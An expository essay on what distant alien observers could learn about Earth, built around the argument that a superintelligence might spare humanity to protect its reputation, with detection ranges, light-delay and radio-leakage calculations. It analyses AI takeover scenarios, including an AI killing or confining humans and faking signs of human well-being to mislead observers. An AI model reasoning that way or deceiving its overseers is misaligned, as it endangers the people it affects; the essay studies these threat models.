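# What distant civilizations could observe of events on Earth across interstellar distances

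## The question a distant observer would have to answer

Earth's clouds and oceans reflect sunlight, its surface and air radiate heat, and for about a century human transmitters have added radio waves. All of this travels outward at the speed of light, and a civilization around another star with good enough telescopes could collect a little of it and work out facts about the planet. Astronomers on Earth do the same when they search other planets for a technosignature, a remotely detectable sign of technology such as a radio signal, an industrial gas or artificial light. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away. Here, an observer is any civilization or machine outside the Solar System that studies Earth. An observer 100 light-years away sees the planet as it was 100 years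 ago.

For decades, people who thought about what a distant observer could learn about Earth mostly wanted to know whether it could detect life or technology here. Some writers on AI now make an argument that requires the observer to learn much more. They hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, might treat humans well even if it cares nothing for them, because other powerful agents may one day learn how it treated them. This reputation argument depends on how much an observer light-years away could find out, a question its supporters raise but mostly leave open.

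### The argument as its supporters make it

One early statement, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023) by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, is a letter to an AI that is assumed to neither love nor hate humans but could use their atoms for something else. It argues that sparing humanity is in the AI's interest, partly because the AI may some day meet powerful extraterrestrials, some of whom may be biological. An AI with a record of treating its biological makers well would look like a safer partner to them. That could help both sides escape prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. The letter argues that even a small chance of such a meeting justifies the resources humans would use up.

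According to the letter, aliens might be able to tell whether the humans they meet descend from the original population or are recent copies of a species the AI had wiped out, either because they had picked up Earth's radio signals or because they are already watching.

The argument requires only that the AI be unable to rule out aliens. It doesn't know whether others exist or what they would care about, it can't undo an extinction (or could do so only with great effort), and it can always kill humans later if sparing them turns out to be pointless. Some supporters add the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which fast-expanding civilizations are rare and young enough that their light has not reached Earth yet. On that model, the AI should expect to encounter another civilization eventually, though perhaps only after hundreds of millions of years.

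The argument works through the AI's beliefs, so its supporters want the AI to read it. Alexey Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for open publication on the internet, where any future system might come across it early in its development. The text is meant to persuade even a "paperclip maximizer" (the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal) to preserve humanity. Miller and Turchin later wrote a more public version under their forum names. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (James_Miller and avturchin, 2025) proposes that humans use existing equipment, such as the transmitters of NASA's Deep Space Network, to warn other civilizations that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. Humans would tell aliens never to run code from Earth until they have somehow verified who controls the planet. The message would also include a rule that aliens should favour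 an AI that has treated its creators well, and that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens build.

Much of the message's intended effect is on the AI on Earth. James_Miller and avturchin note that the message would at least enter the AI's training data. They also suggest aiming it at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, because a misaligned AI would then have to wait some five million years for a signal's round trip before it could conclude that nobody had heard. But an AI that discounts the distant future has little reason to fear a sanction that far off.

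### Which versions need someone to look

In the mildest version, outsiders prefer to deal with an AI that has a good record. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* makes the same point about rival AIs, arguing that if one kills humans and takes their possessions, the others may see this as a breach of property rights and trust it less in trade.

In a harsher version, outsiders punish bad behaviour. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) helps to explain why anyone would want them to. It assumes an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and finds that such an AI still cooperates when humans can credibly impose sanctions on it. The lack of credible sanctions is the first of three conditions that together leave humanity badly off, and the paper finds no third party to enforce good behaviour in humanity's place. Distant civilizations are in effect candidates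 for that role, but they could do little enforcing if they couldn't see the offence.

The third version is about joining an existing group. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities (such as galactic civilizations, the operators of a simulation, or a deity) whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These entities may uphold norms, and a new superintelligence would have prudential reasons to follow them. Existing members could find a cooperative newcomer more valuable as a trading partner than a quarrelsome one. Bostrom's draft does not list kindness to one's creators among the norms, though it comes closest when it suggests that the host might care about the welfare of individuals in regions it does not control. Anyone who argues that the cosmic host would protect humans still has to show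 that its norms cover how a superintelligence treats its creators.

Even with that step in place, the members would have trouble checking an applicant's record. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical essay from early 2026, points out that civilizations separated by interstellar distances face long delays, narrow bandwidth and a poor view of one another. Commitments about events deep inside a civilization's territory may be hard to verify, so norms that develop through contact might cover only what the parties can check at the border where they meet. This is a particular problem for Earth, because the home planet of an expanding superintelligence lies near the middle of its territory. If the AI has spread 1,000 light-years in every direction before it meets anyone, the new neighbour sees Earth from at least 1,000 light-years away, across space that the AI controls.

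Other versions of the argument don't depend on astronomical observation. In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act on the prediction. In simulation arguments, the AI can't tell whether its world is real or a test. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) treats the two as basically the same deal. In its version, humans who succeed in building a safe superintelligence run many simulations of young AIs that have just seized power, and give ten real planets to each one that leaves its simulated humans alone. An AI that suspects it is in such a simulation is better off giving up one planet for a chance at ten. Whoever runs a simulation can inspect all of it, so the limits of astronomy don't matter.

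### What the sceptics say

Matolcsi quotes and answers Nate Soares's objections to the simulation deal. Soares sees no particular reason to expect that simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. He also doubts that the humans who succeed could offer enough in return. If 75 even-odds quantum events separate success from failure, the branches of reality in which humans succeed have so little weight that all their matter might not secure a single star for the humans who fail. Matolcsi replies that humanity's odds are surely better than that, especially counting from 200 years ago rather than from the present.

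The best-known objection to the reputation argument concerns its premise that sparing humans would take little of an AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors and takes all of its light. This would make it a Type II civilization on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, meaning one that uses the whole power output of its star. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times what humanity uses now. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a gap for it would deprive the AI of less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would refuse, and Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the sacrifice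 is likewise no reason to expect an AI to spare Earth.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* agrees that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very weak motive could then be enough for the AI to spare them, and the post lists trade with aliens the AI later meets as one possible source of that motive. A commenter objected that a billionth of everything may still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI with a mild liking for humans would rather have the galaxy. The reply was that the estimate concerns an AI that would actually give up that share of its resources to keep humans alive, which is a stronger condition than a mild liking.

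The Arnault comparison seems to weaken the hope that an AI would be charitable more than it weakens the reputation argument. Arnault would presumably give up $77.18 for something worth $100. The AI is supposed to gain a reputation in return, so the dispute becomes whether there is any reputation to gain.

### Observe, attribute, act

For the AI's conduct on Earth to earn it a reputation, someone has to observe the conduct, attribute it to the right agent, and act on it. A little algebra shows how much weight this carries. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI ever meets an agent able to help or harm it, and $V$ the share of its eventual resources that depends on that agent's goodwill. Let $g$ be the probability that the agent extends its goodwill if the AI treated humans well, and $b$ the probability that it does so if the AI treated them badly. If good treatment costs the AI a share $c$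 of its resources, reputation gives it a reason to treat humans well when

$$p\,(g-b)\,V > c.$$

Suppose that $c$ is one billionth and, purely for illustration, that $p$ and $V$ are each 1%. Then $g-b$ has to exceed only one in 100,000. This low bar makes the argument attractive. But if the agent would see the same thing in both cases, $g$ equals $b$, and the left side is zero however large the stakes are. The difference could also be negative, if the agent prefers ruthless partners.

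Observation can fail simply because the observer is too far away, has too small a telescope, or looks in the wrong century. A clever AI could also mislead the observer by faking signs of human well-being.

Attribution is a separate problem. An observer who saw the lights of Earth's cities go out over ten years could not tell from this alone whether the cause was a nuclear war, a plague, a hostile AI, or a population that chose to move underground. Even an observer who somehow knew that an AI was responsible would need to know which one, since Earth may produce several and the one the observer meets may not be the one that did it.

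It is also uncertain whether any observer would respond. The observer would need the power to help or harm the AI, and if it is 100 light-years away, its response can't reach Earth until at least 200 years after the event. It would also need a motive. One commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing as an unfriendly AI, asked why other unfriendly AIs would trust it less in their dealings for having wiped out humans. And if sparing humanity takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, a suspicious stranger learns very little from it about whether the AI would keep a promise that took a tenth of them. The AI could give stronger evidence by being far more generous to humans than their survival requires, but the observer would find that generosity much harder to detect than survival.

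### Five questions

"Treated its creators well" is too vague for anyone to check. It could describe billions of people running their own affairs, or a few thousand whom the AI keeps alive in conditions nobody would choose. The reward proposed in Matolcsi depends on such details: the AI would get ten planets for leaving humans alone, with a deduction for those who die in the takeover; two planets if only some population survives in freedom; and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't really disapprove of. To apply a scale like this, a distant observer would have to answer five questions. Every way of studying Earth, from a radio dish to a probe in orbit, can be scored by how many of them it would let the observer answer.

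1. Is there technology? An observer who finds chlorofluorocarbons in Earth's air, gases that come almost entirely from factories, can answer yes.
2. Are the humans alive? A radar that sweeps the sky every few seconds looks the same from another star whether a person or a program runs it.
3. How many are there? *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, on average across the possible outcomes, but puts complete extinction at only about 25%. Much of the probability therefore lies on partial losses, and four billion survivors could light up the same continents as eight billion.
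4. How do they live? The same post considers an AI that boils the oceans and keeps humans alive in a shelter. An exact headcount would not distinguish a million people in that shelter from a million free people on an island.
5. Who is responsible? If half of humanity vanishes within a year, the cause may be a war that humans started, or a pandemic that an AI released to weaken them. The death toll could be identical, and only the pandemic should count against the AI.

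## Working out which year the light comes from

Whichever of the five questions an observer tries to answer, the answer will describe Earth in some past year. To work out which year, the observer needs to know how far away Earth is. Astronomers on Earth measure the distance to a nearby star from its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as Earth moves around the Sun, and an observer on another planet could measure the distance to the Sun in the same way. A 1% error at 3,000 light-years would shift every date by 30 years, but the observer would still see events in the right order and at almost exactly their normal speed.

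An observer that sees something puzzling can't get a quick answer by asking Earth. Its question would take as long to reach Earth as the light took to reach the observer, and the reply would take as long again.

### A takeover in 2035

Suppose an AI takes control of Earth in 2035. An observer $d$ light-years away can't see this before $2035 + d$, and nothing it sends in response can reach Earth before $2035 + 2d$.

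| Distance (light-years) | News arrives | What the observer sees before then | Earliest response at Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2045 | In 2026, the Earth of 2016; after that, the last years of human control | 2055 |
| 100 | 2135 | In 2026, the Earth of 1926; after that, the arrival of television, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and computers | 2235 |
| 1,300 | 3335 | In 2026, the Earth of 726; no heavy industry until about 3100 | 4635 |
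| 3,000 | 5035 | In 2026, the Earth of about 975 BC; no heavy industry until about 4800 | 8035 |

The two farther observers would see Earth as it was before the modern era. According to *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022), the information that Earth hosts a technological civilization has not travelled beyond about a hundred light-years. This limit is a little too strict for an observer with enormous telescopes. Osmanov (2023), in *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, counts the pyramids of Egypt among the things an advanced civilization might make out from 3,000 light-years. But light from the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957, has travelled only about 70 light-years.

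The last column assumes a response that travels at the speed of light, such as a message. Ships would take far longer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, thinks it plausible that a very old civilization could travel at 1% of light speed. At that speed, a ship that left from 100 light-years away when the news arrived would reach Earth around the year 12,135.

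What an observer sees also depends on when it looks. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, describes a signal that lasts $L$ years as a hollow shell of radiation, $L$ light-years thick, which spreads outward at light speed. Observers can detect the signal only while they are inside the shell. Grimaldi applies this to alien signals reaching Earth, but the same geometry applies to signals leaving Earth. Suppose that Earth's modern technology became visible in 1900 and that the AI shut it all down in 2035. The shell would be 135 light-years thick, and it would pass an observer 1,300 light-years away between 3200 and 3335. If that observer looked only in 3100 and 3400, it would miss the signal entirely. If the AI instead kept the machines running, the shell would keep getting thicker, and it might contain nothing that marks 2035 as special.

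### How far away the observers might be

Nobody has found another civilization, so every estimate of the distance to the nearest one comes from a model. Osmanov is interested in Type II civilizations, because only they could build the telescopes that the calculation requires, and counts them with the Drake equation. This multiplies the rate at which the galaxy forms stars by the number of habitable planets per star, by the chances that such a planet develops life, intelligence and technology, and by the number of years a civilization lasts. With three new stars a year, 0.4 habitable planets per star and a lifetime of 3,000 years, Osmanov gets at most

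$$3 \times 0.4 \times 1 \times 3{,}000 = 3{,}600$$

civilizations. Spread evenly over a flat disc the size of the galaxy, they would be about 1,300 light-years apart. With 650 civilizations the spacing is about 3,000 light-years.

The weak point in this calculation is the 1, which treats life, intelligence and technology as certain on every habitable planet. Osmanov's range goes as low as six civilizations, which would be about 32,000 light-years apart by the same formula. The lifetime is also an assumption. Osmanov uses 3,000 years because a civilization like ours would need roughly that long to reach Type II if its industry grew by 1% a year, and notes that longer lifetimes would raise the count. The even spacing is another simplification. If civilizations were scattered at random over the disc, the nearest would on average be about half as far away.

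The results of models of this kind depend heavily on how long civilizations last. Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, assume that a suitable planet develops a communicating civilization in about the time Earth took, and that the civilization lasts only 100 years. They get 36 civilizations, with the nearest at most 17,000 light-years away, though their error range runs from 7,000 to about 50,000. Their count is proportional to the lifetime, so if civilizations lasted a million years, there would be 360,000 of them, and the nearest would probably be within a few hundred light-years.

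Scherf and Lammer (2025) are much more pessimistic about how often civilizations arise. In *How Common Are Biological ETIs in the Galaxy?*, they assume that a civilization needs plate tectonics, an atmosphere with at least 18% oxygen (enough for fire, and so for smelting metal) and enough carbon dioxide to sustain photosynthesis for billions of years. They conclude that civilizations must last at least 280,000 years on average for even one other to exist alongside ours, and that it could be about 33,000 light-years away. In their most optimistic case, a new civilization appears in the galaxy about once in 280,000 years, compared with more than once a year in Osmanov's. Their rate doesn't yet include the chance that life begins at all, which nobody can estimate.

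Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, regard the last four factors of the Drake equation as wholly unknown. They also warn against reasoning from Earth's example, which Westby and Conselice do, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where technological life arose, however rare such planets are. Kipping and Lewis expect technological life to be either almost everywhere or almost nowhere, since anything in between requires civilizations to appear and die out at closely matched rates. Astronomers have seen no sign that it is almost everywhere. Even Osmanov's figure of 3,600 civilizations is close to almost nowhere, at about one for every eleven million habitable planets.

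Zuckerman argues that no more than about 100,000 civilizations in the galaxy can be trying hard to communicate, because otherwise astronomers should have noticed one nearby, though the surveys behind this figure are still incomplete. A tighter limit of about 10,000 comes from the apparent absence of alien probes, given that some two million old Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light-years of Earth in the past two billion years. Grimaldi finds that if alien signals have reached Earth unnoticed since 1960, the long-lived sources humans could detect today are probably more than 1,000 light-years away. But both results apply only to civilizations that reveal themselves. The reputation argument requires only that someone is watching, and these limits don't rule out silent watchers.

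The nearest observer might also be much closer than the nearest planet where a civilization evolved. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that the Drake equation implicitly treats civilizations as staying on one planet. A civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in a million years, and Earth has existed long enough for 4,500 such crossings. About three quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun. An outpost ten light-years away is therefore possible even if its builders evolved on the far side of the galaxy.

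The grabby aliens model puts other civilizations much farther away. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that life had to pass several very unlikely steps to reach the human level. The chance of having passed $n$ such steps by time $t$ rises as $t^n$, and their middle estimate for $n$ is 6. Most civilizations should then appear long after today, on planets of stars that outlive the Sun, which makes humans look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that civilizations can arise only before fast-expanding ones fill the universe, which will happen soon.

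They estimate that each of these civilizations ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the present density of galaxies, the civilizations would be spaced roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Our descendants, or our AI, would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In the model, they expand at more than half the speed of light, which also explains why we see none of them. A civilization that spreads almost as fast as its own light arrives soon after it becomes visible, so at any given time it can be seen from few places it hasn't already reached.

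Including quiet civilizations does little to raise the chance of an observer in our galaxy. To expect that even one other civilization has ever existed here, humans would have to assume more than ten thousand quiet civilizations for every expanding one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years.

Part of the evidence for such an empty neighbourhood is that astronomers have seen no alien territory, which is good evidence only if expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without changing how whole galaxies look. Hanson and colleagues also allow for the possibility that alien territory looks only subtly different and astronomers have missed it.

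So an AI could reasonably assign some probability to any distance from ten light-years, for an outpost, to a billion light-years, for a border. 1,300 light-years is useful for worked examples, but there is little reason to treat it as a best estimate.

### When the AI follows its own light

The table above assumes that the AI stays at home. An AI that wants resources will probably expand, and the observer will then have to deal with the AI itself as well as evidence of it.

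Let the AI leave Earth at the moment of the takeover and spread at a fraction $b$ of the speed of light (here $b$ is a speed, not the probability in the earlier inequality). The light from the takeover reaches an observer $d$ light-years away after $d$ years, and the AI arrives after $d/b$ years. The warning time, in years, is the difference:

$$W = \frac{d}{b} - d = d\left(\frac{1}{b} - 1\right).$$

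An observer 1,000 light-years away would have 1,000 years of warning if the AI travels at half the speed of light, 111 years at 0.9 and 10 years at 0.99. Any years the AI waits before setting out would add to the warning.

For a given speed of approach, warning time grows in proportion to distance, which James_Miller and avturchin give as another reason to aim their message at Andromeda. A civilization there would have about 25,000 years of warning before the arrival of something traveling at 0.99 of light speed.

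An observer that is also expanding gets less warning, because it is moving towards the AI. If two civilizations start a billion light-years apart at the same moment and both spread at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, light that left Earth at the start reaches the other civilization's border after 667 million years, and the two borders meet after a billion. That leaves 333 million years of warning, a third of what a stationary observer would get. If both spread at 99% of the speed of light, the warning is about 2.5 million years. These are still long times, but each side also has a vast territory to coordinate.

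Whether a warning helps depends on how strong the observer already is. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a forum post, assumes that an expanding AI's resources grow roughly as the cube of the time since it began, because it fills a sphere. Suppose the observer is a single-planet civilization that starts to expand only when the news arrives, at the same speed as the AI. By the time the AI could reach the observer's home planet, the AI has been growing for $d/b$ years and the observer for $W$ years. The observer has had a fraction $1-b$ of the AI's time, so it has about $(1-b)^3$ of the AI's resources. That is an eighth at half the speed of light, a thousandth at 0.9 and a millionth at 0.99. These figures overstate the observer's share, since the two would meet partway, when the observer had had even less time to grow.

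An AI that expands quickly has little to fear from civilizations that were small when news of it reached them. Only civilizations that were already large could punish it, and to be deterred, the AI would have to believe that some of these exist within reach.

### What a late penalty is worth

An AI that values the near future more than the distant future gives less weight to later penalties. If its discount rate is $r$ per year, it multiplies a penalty $T$ years away by about $e^{-rT}$. Since the earliest response takes a full round trip, $T$ is at least $2d$.

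| Discount rate per year | Penalty from 10 light-years | From 100 | From 1,300 | From 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 5 in a trillion | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a civilization 1,300 light-years away has almost no deterrent effect. Even if the AI were certain to meet that civilization, and all its resources depended on how it had treated humans, a weight of 5 in a trillion would make the benefit 200 times smaller than the billionth of its resources that it might give up to spare them. If the AI gives up those resources from the start, no observer more than about 1,040 light-years away could make good treatment worthwhile at this rate. If the chance of a meeting and the share of resources at stake are each 1%, as in the earlier illustration, the limit falls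 to about 580 light-years.

A perfectly patient AI does not discount the future, so a penalty in the year 8035 matters as much to it as one tomorrow. An AI that cares only about how much of the universe it ends up with would be like this. Most of the disagreement about whether distant observers can deter an AI is therefore about the AI's goals, not astronomy. The difference between AIs that discount and AIs that don't is greater under the grabby aliens model, because over a billion years even a discount rate of one in a million per year reduces a penalty to practically nothing.

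Delay matters even to a patient AI, though, because the observer may not last. Suppose civilizations last 3,000 years on average, as in Osmanov's calculation, and have the same small chance of ending each year. A civilization that exists 1,300 light-years away in 2035 then has about a 65% chance of still existing when the news arrives. The AI should reduce the expected penalty accordingly.

The delay also helps humanity a little, as the plan to signal Andromeda assumes. If the AI has received no reply a century after the takeover, it can conclude only that no one within 50 light-years saw the event and immediately answered at light speed. That radius grows by half a light-year with each further year of silence, but an observer within it may have seen the event and decided to wait.

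### What changes after the light has left

An AI's conduct can change while the light is travelling. If the AI treats humans well for a century and then kills them all in 2135, an observer 1,300 light-years away will see only good treatment until 3435. To trust the AI, the observer has to assume that the behaviour it sees is a guide to how the AI has behaved in the 1,300 years since.

The problem gets worse if the AI travels to the observer. Suppose it leaves Earth in 2035 at 0.99 of the speed of light to meet an observer 1,000 light-years away. It arrives in 3045, when the observer's latest view of Earth dates from 2045, so the observer has seen only ten of the 1,010 years of the AI's conduct since departure. In general, the observer has seen a fraction $1-b$ of that record, where $b$ is the AI's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The faster the AI travels, the shorter the period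 of good behaviour it needs to have shown by the time they meet. The observer could insist on watching for longer before agreeing to anything, but the AI would already have arrived.

Several observers working together would not do much better. In 2135, when an observer 100 light-years from Earth sees the takeover, one 1,300 light-years away still sees Earth as it was in 835. The nearer observer can pass on what it saw, perhaps in more detail than the other could ever get, but its message can't overtake the light from Earth. The observers can't reach a joint verdict until the slowest exchange among them is complete. Kipping and Lewis call a single culture spanning the galaxy highly contrived, because no influence travels faster than light. A common policy of punishing AIs that mistreat their creators would face the same difficulty.

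The AI can't take back light that has already left Earth. Its ships are slower than light, so they will never catch up with the images of 2035, and treating people well later won't remove a massacre from them. If it wants those images to look better, it has to act before or during the takeover. It also can't change the light that left before it existed. An observer 100 light-years away will receive the light of 2026 in 2126 whatever happens in 2035, and will be able to compare that ordinary human Earth with whatever comes next.

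## Listening for radio leakage

Radio is the sign of human activity that an observer could detect from farthest away. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) estimated how far away a copy of humanity could detect each sign of human technology, using only telescopes that humans have or will soon have. The distances range from 8,600 km, for equipment left on the Moon, to 12,000 light-years, for the planetary radar that astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets. No sign other than radio was detectable from six light-years away. Nearly all of this radio is leakage, which escapes into space but isn't intended for anyone there.

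### What sets the range

A dish concentrates a transmitter's power into a beam, so an observer inside the beam sees a much brighter source than one outside it. Engineers measure this brightness by the equivalent isotropic radiated power, or EIRP, which is the power a transmitter would need to look as bright in all directions as it does along its beam. NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to distant spacecraft, typically transmits 20 kilowatts. Along the beam of one of its 70-metre dishes, the signal is 21 million times brighter than if the same power were spread equally in all directions, for an EIRP of about 420 billion watts. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had an EIRP of 20 trillion watts, about as much power as all of humanity uses on average. But the Deep Space Network's narrowest beam is only 0.038 degrees wide, so it reaches about one part in 36 million of the sky.

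Range also depends on bandwidth, the span of frequencies the signal occupies. A receiver picks up noise at every frequency it listens to, so an observer who collects a signal spread over 20 million hertz lets in 20 million times as much noise as one who collects the same power from a channel one hertz wide.

At a distance $d$, a transmitter with EIRP $P$ delivers $P/4\pi d^2$ watts to each square metre. Suppose the receiver's own noise is equivalent to $N$ watts per square metre per hertz, or $NB$ over a bandwidth $B$. The observer can subtract the average noise, so only its random fluctuation matters. In a time $\tau$ the receiver takes about $B\tau$ independent readings, and averaging them leaves a fluctuation of $NB/\sqrt{B\tau}$, which is the same as $N\sqrt{B/\tau}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal strength divided by this fluctuation, and 5 is a common threshold for detection.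 Setting the ratio equal to a threshold $s$ and solving for distance gives the equation that Sheikh and colleagues use:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{P}{4\pi s N}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{B}}}.$$

For planetary radar, they take an EIRP of 2 × 10¹³ watts, a bandwidth of 0.01 Hz and one hour of listening. The receiver is the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia, with a noise level of 1.5 janskys (1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz). The weakest signal that passes the threshold is then

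$$5 \times 1.5\times10^{-26} \times \sqrt{0.01/3600} = 1.25\times10^{-28}\ \text{watts per square metre},$$

and the radar fades to this level at

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\times10^{13}}{4\pi \times 1.25\times10^{-28}}} \approx 1.13\times10^{20}\ \text{metres},$$

or about 11,900 light-years.

Range grows with the square root of the EIRP, but only with the fourth root of the listening time. To hear ten times as far, an observer has to listen 10,000 times as long or build a telescope with 100 times the collecting area.

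Sheikh and colleagues apply the same equation to four kinds of signal. Only two of the four distances they publish follow from their stated inputs.

| Signal | EIRP used | Bandwidth | Published range (light-years) | Range from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 20 trillion W | 0.01 Hz | 12,000 | 11,900 |
| Deep Space Network | 965 million W | 0.01 Hz | 65 | 83 |
| Mobile phone towers (4G) | 4 billion W | 20 million Hz | 4.0 | 0.80 |
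| A spacecraft like Voyager | 1.32 million W | 1 Hz | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The mismatch for phone towers matters most. If the phone network is detectable out to 4.0 light-years, an observer at the nearest star would only just miss it, but if the range is 0.8 light-years, the observer would need a telescope with about 28 times the collecting area. Sheikh and colleagues also note that their figure of 4 billion watts is not a true effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP) and is probably too low.

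The published EIRP for the Deep Space Network also looks much too low for the 400-kilowatt transmitter and 70-metre dish it is supposed to describe. In the frequency band in question, the dish's beam is about 3.4 times as wide as the narrowest one, so it concentrates power about one-eleventh as much. Even so, the EIRP would be around 700 billion watts, more than 700 times the published value. With this correction and the same 0.01 Hz bandwidth, the range would be about 2,300 light-years. The radar and Voyager distances are correct under their own assumptions, but the 65 and 4.0 light-year figures are not reliable enough to quote.

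### Why 12,000 light-years is optimistic

The radar figure depends heavily on the 0.01 Hz bandwidth, the finest frequency resolution radar astronomers use. The coded message that Arecibo beamed at a star cluster in 1974 was about 10 Hz wide. At that bandwidth, the same equation gives about 2,100 light-years.

An observer would also struggle to keep such a narrow signal in one channel. Earth's rotation alone can shift a signal at 2.4 billion hertz by about a quarter of a hertz every second, so the signal could cross more than a thousand channels of 0.01 Hz within a minute. The observer can correct for this only by trying many possible drift rates. Sheikh and colleagues do not account for this drift or for the blurring of signals by thin gas in space, which they say could matter beyond several thousand light-years.

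Some of that blurring happens near the transmitter's own star. Breakthrough Listen's *Space weather around distant stars could be hiding alien signals* (2026) reports Vishal Gajjar and Grayce Brown's finding that turbulent gas around a star can smear a pure tone over a wider range of frequencies before it leaves the star's system. This lowers the signal's peak without reducing its total power. Gas between the stars has a similar effect, and *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) points out that it may limit the distance at which narrowband searches can detect a signal, once the smeared signal is wider than the search channel.

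Wider channels avoid most of this. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, uses 3 Hz channels and finds that interstellar blurring has no material effect at that width, even across the whole galaxy. Signals from Sun-like stars are also mostly unaffected by blurring near the star. An observer with 3 Hz channels could detect Arecibo's radar out to about 2,900 light-years, which seems more realistic than 12,000. The signal would still twinkle, as starlight does, and Margot estimates that for many lines of sight the chance of detecting a signal at the nominal threshold is only about 30%.

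*A Deep SETI Search for Technosignatures in the TRAPPIST-1 System with FAST* (2025) reports that five 20-minute observations of a star about 40 light-years away could have detected a steady, narrowband transmitter with an EIRP of 14 billion watts. Arecibo's radar had about 1,400 times that EIRP, so the search should have found a similar radar there if its beam had reached Earth during those observations.

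Radar's main weakness as a sign of anything is that the beam follows an asteroid or a planet and crosses the stars behind it only by chance. Someone near one of those stars would get a single pulse and probably never another. Centauri Dreams' *Quantifying the Chances of a Technosignature* (2025) describes such a signal as a "fleeting and non-repeating curiosity". The 1974 message has not yet reached the full range at which it could be detected, having travelled only about 52 light-years so far.

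### Transmitters that run every day

Ordinary transmitters are much weaker along any one line of sight, but they run all the time and reach most of the sky. In 1978, Sullivan, Brown and Wetherill published the first serious study of what an outsider could learn by eavesdropping on these transmitters. They concluded that military radars and television stations were the most detectable. A television station of that era put much of its power into a carrier, a steady tone at a fixed frequency, which made it easy to pick out. A few thousand very powerful transmitters produced most of Earth's radio leakage.

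Much of that has since changed, as viewers moved to cable and the internet and billions of people bought mobile phones. Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023), in *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers*, used a public database of more than 30 million tower records. They grouped the towers into squares 20 degrees on a side and calculated how much power they would send towards three nearby stars as Earth turned. Each tower emits at most a few hundred watts, beamed towards the horizon, so an observer gets the most power from a region just as it comes into view or disappears. The highest total was about 4 billion watts, from 4G towers on the east coast of China as seen from the star HD 95735, 8.3 light-years away. Handsets would add roughly a tenth as much.

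This is far too little for a telescope like the 100-metre dish at Green Bank in West Virginia. Saide and colleagues find that for such a telescope to detect the towers in five minutes from ten light-years away, their EIRP would have to be 1.4 × 10¹³ watts, about 3,600 times what they emit. Even a full-scale Square Kilometre Array listening for hours would need 3 × 10¹¹ watts at that distance. It could therefore detect the towers' actual emissions from a little over one light-year away, which is much closer to the recalculated range of 0.8 light-years than to the published 4.0.

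Airport radar may be detectable from much farther away. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025), Saide and Garrett estimate that the world's airport radars together send out a signal of 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which a telescope like Green Bank could detect from 200 light-years away. Military radars reach about 10¹⁴ watts, in a pattern that sweeps the sky like a lighthouse and can look a hundred times stronger from some places than from others. The airport figure makes sense only as an EIRP, not as the power emitted, because it is a hundred times the power humanity uses. The distance is plausible on that reading, since the range equation gives about 200 light-years for Green Bank if the signal fills a bandwidth of roughly 30 million hertz and the observer listens for an hour.

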